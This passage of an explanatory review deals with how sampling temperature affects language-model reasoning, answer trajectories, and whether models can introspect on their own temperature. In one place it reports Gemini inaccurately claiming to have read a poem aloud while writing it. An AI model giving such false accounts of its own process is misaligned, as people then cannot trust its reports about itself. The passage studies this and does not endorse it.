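where the average uses the current probabilities. As the temperature falls, the average logit rises steadily, so the slope can change sign only once and the token's probability can have only one peak. The likeliest token's logit is always above the average, so its probability falls steadily as the temperature rises. No such proof covers long answers, since the chance of a right answer then adds up many texts, each with its own chain of probabilities. It is striking that the simple shape survives anyway. It suggests that the model's final answers respond to temperature in roughly the way a single choice among many options would, though it doesn't show that the model makes such a choice anywhere.

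Wu and colleagues claim that models can solve some hard questions only at particular temperatures. Combining attempts from all their temperatures solved an average of 7.3 percentage points more problems than T = 0.6 alone. In their main example, Qwen3-4B solved a problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. But if its true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, it would fail all 1,024 attempts at T = 0.9 about 13% of the time. The combined temperatures also had about twelve times as many attempts, although Wu and colleagues report that, once they excluded lucky guesses, 13,312 attempts at a single temperature solved no problems that 1,024 hadn't. Orly and colleagues find that mixing temperatures has a smaller advantage, most of which disappears if they choose the single temperature to suit the number of attempts.

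Wu and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence that temperature affects the network's later states. They calculated the entropy of each next token from the probabilities before temperature was applied, then averaged it over each reasoning text. This average rose with the sampling temperature. They explain that a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common in the text, which raises the entropy of the whole sequence. Log-probabilities recorded before temperature is applied therefore still depend partly on the sampling temperature when the model writes the text itself, but not when the text is fixed.

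### Following an answer while it forms

If temperature affects the answer by changing the sampled text, it matters when the model settles on an answer. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines a trajectory as the sequence of probability distributions over final answers, one for each point in the reasoning. Researchers estimate these trajectories in two main ways.

Researchers can interrupt the model and make it answer at once. *STEP* (2026) adds a short prompt after each reasoning step and reads the probability of each listed option from the logits, so the sampler's temperature needn't affect the reading. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) ends the reasoning after each step and has the model write its answer. It argues that models often settle on an answer early. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses a similar method to look for the step after which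 the answer no longer changes.

Researchers can also let the model finish many times from the same point and count how often it reaches each answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) did this for 180 questions per model. When the models were wrong, they were seldom locked into the wrong answer from the start, and the model that reasoned at length more often drifted towards its wrong answer than jumped to it. That leaves more room for a sampled word to change the outcome than an early decision would. A model can have a settled answer if interrupted and still be likely to change it if it continues, so the two findings needn't conflict. Once the answer is settled whether the model is interrupted or continues, temperature mostly changes the wording.

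How much sampled reasoning can change the final answer depends on the task. In *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, models chose the same option with and without written reasoning on 90 to 97% of items. Changing the temperature from 0 to each vendor's recommended setting made no significant difference for any of eleven models.

Measuring uncertainty by counting sampled continuations makes the measurement depend on temperature again. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) sampled five short completions after each step and checked whether the entropy of the answers fell steadily. Accuracy was higher on questions where it did, by 23.1 points with completions sampled at T = 0.3, 16.6 at T = 0.5 and 21.9 at T = 0.7. The paper's explanation is that a low temperature understates the model's uncertainty and a high one adds noise unrelated to it. This assumes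 the expression view, because a temperature setting can only understate an uncertainty that doesn't depend on temperature.

When a model reasons at T = 1, its chance of reaching a given answer may rise or fall as it writes, but the expected change is zero. In the Fincher example, the chance of ending in "Yes" is 0.80 before the model writes its memory and either 0.95 or 0.20 afterwards, which still averages 0.80. Similarly, a rational person who is about to look at evidence can't expect it to make her more confident on average, or she should be more confident already. If the memory is sampled at T = 0.5, the chance of "Yes" after it, still measured at T = 1, averages 0.91. The model's confidence therefore rises predictably, as if the person had chosen a newspaper that usually supports her view. This seems the best reason to say that a low temperature distorts how beliefs form in a long answer.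 However, the distortion is relative to the model's own probabilities at T = 1, which may or may not be accurate.

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) proves that the chance of a correct answer rises on average over the course of reasoning texts that end correctly, and interprets this as "evidence accumulation". But selecting the texts that end correctly is enough to produce the rise. In the Fincher example at T = 1, the average chance of a correct answer after the memory is 0.80 over all texts. Among the texts that end in "Yes" it is 0.91, because 95% of them contain the right memory. The rise would occur even if the early words of the reasoning were chosen at random and the model then stayed consistent with them.

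### Whether a model can tell its own temperature

A model that knew its temperature could adjust for it, for example by giving less weight to its own earlier words if they were sampled at a high temperature. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature. It usually replied that it didn't have one. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. In their examples, at T = 0.5 it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At T = 1.5 it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding for love and answered "HIGH".

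Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection in a "lightweight" sense. They call a report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause it. Here the temperature affected the sentence, which affected the report. By the same definition, they reject Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem, in which it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. They offer the temperature reports as examples, not as a measure of how often the model is right, and note that it sometimes got the answer wrong.

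In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply that this definition is too easy to meet. If an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, he can correctly report that he has a fever, but he hasn't introspected. They say introspection requires a process that is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

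Song and colleagues ran two experiments with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, they asked for a factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In the second, the researchers compared these self-reports with judgements that the same model and other models made from only the prompt and the sentence. No method did better than chance, and the self-reports were no more accurate than the judgements of other models.

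These results undermine the idea that the models had any special access to their temperature, but a model does have one advantage over an outside reader, because it can compute how probable each word was under its own weights. Suppose a text contains 100 choices between two words with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The less likely word will appear about 6 times at T = 0.5, 20 times at T = 1 and 33 times at T = 2, so a reader who knows those probabilities could estimate the temperature quite well. A sentence with ten such choices would contain about one, two or three of the less likely words, which is much weaker evidence. A reader who knows the probabilities also wouldn't mistake a crazy sentence for one sampled at a high temperature, because crazy words are likely after a request for a crazy sentence. The models' mistakes suggest that they judged the style and didn't use the probabilities.

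Even a model that did use them would be inferring its temperature from its text. A second copy of the network could make the same inference from the same text, so the report would be self-knowledge only in the sense that the inference requires the right network. *The End of Manual Decoding* (2025) describes a design called AutoDeco that might allow something closer to introspection. Small added networks predict the temperature for each token from the model's final activation. The activity that produced the setting is then inside the network, and a later report could in principle draw on it without relying on the sampled words.

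Comșa and Shanahan argue that a model couldn't have learned its temperature in training, because the user sets it for each conversation. But developers fix the temperature for 33 of the 205 models in the catalogue of *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), and a developer that always uses one setting could train the model to state it. The model would then report its temperature correctly whether it had written a crazy sentence or a factual one, but the report would come from training and wouldn't be evidence that the model had detected anything about its own sampling.
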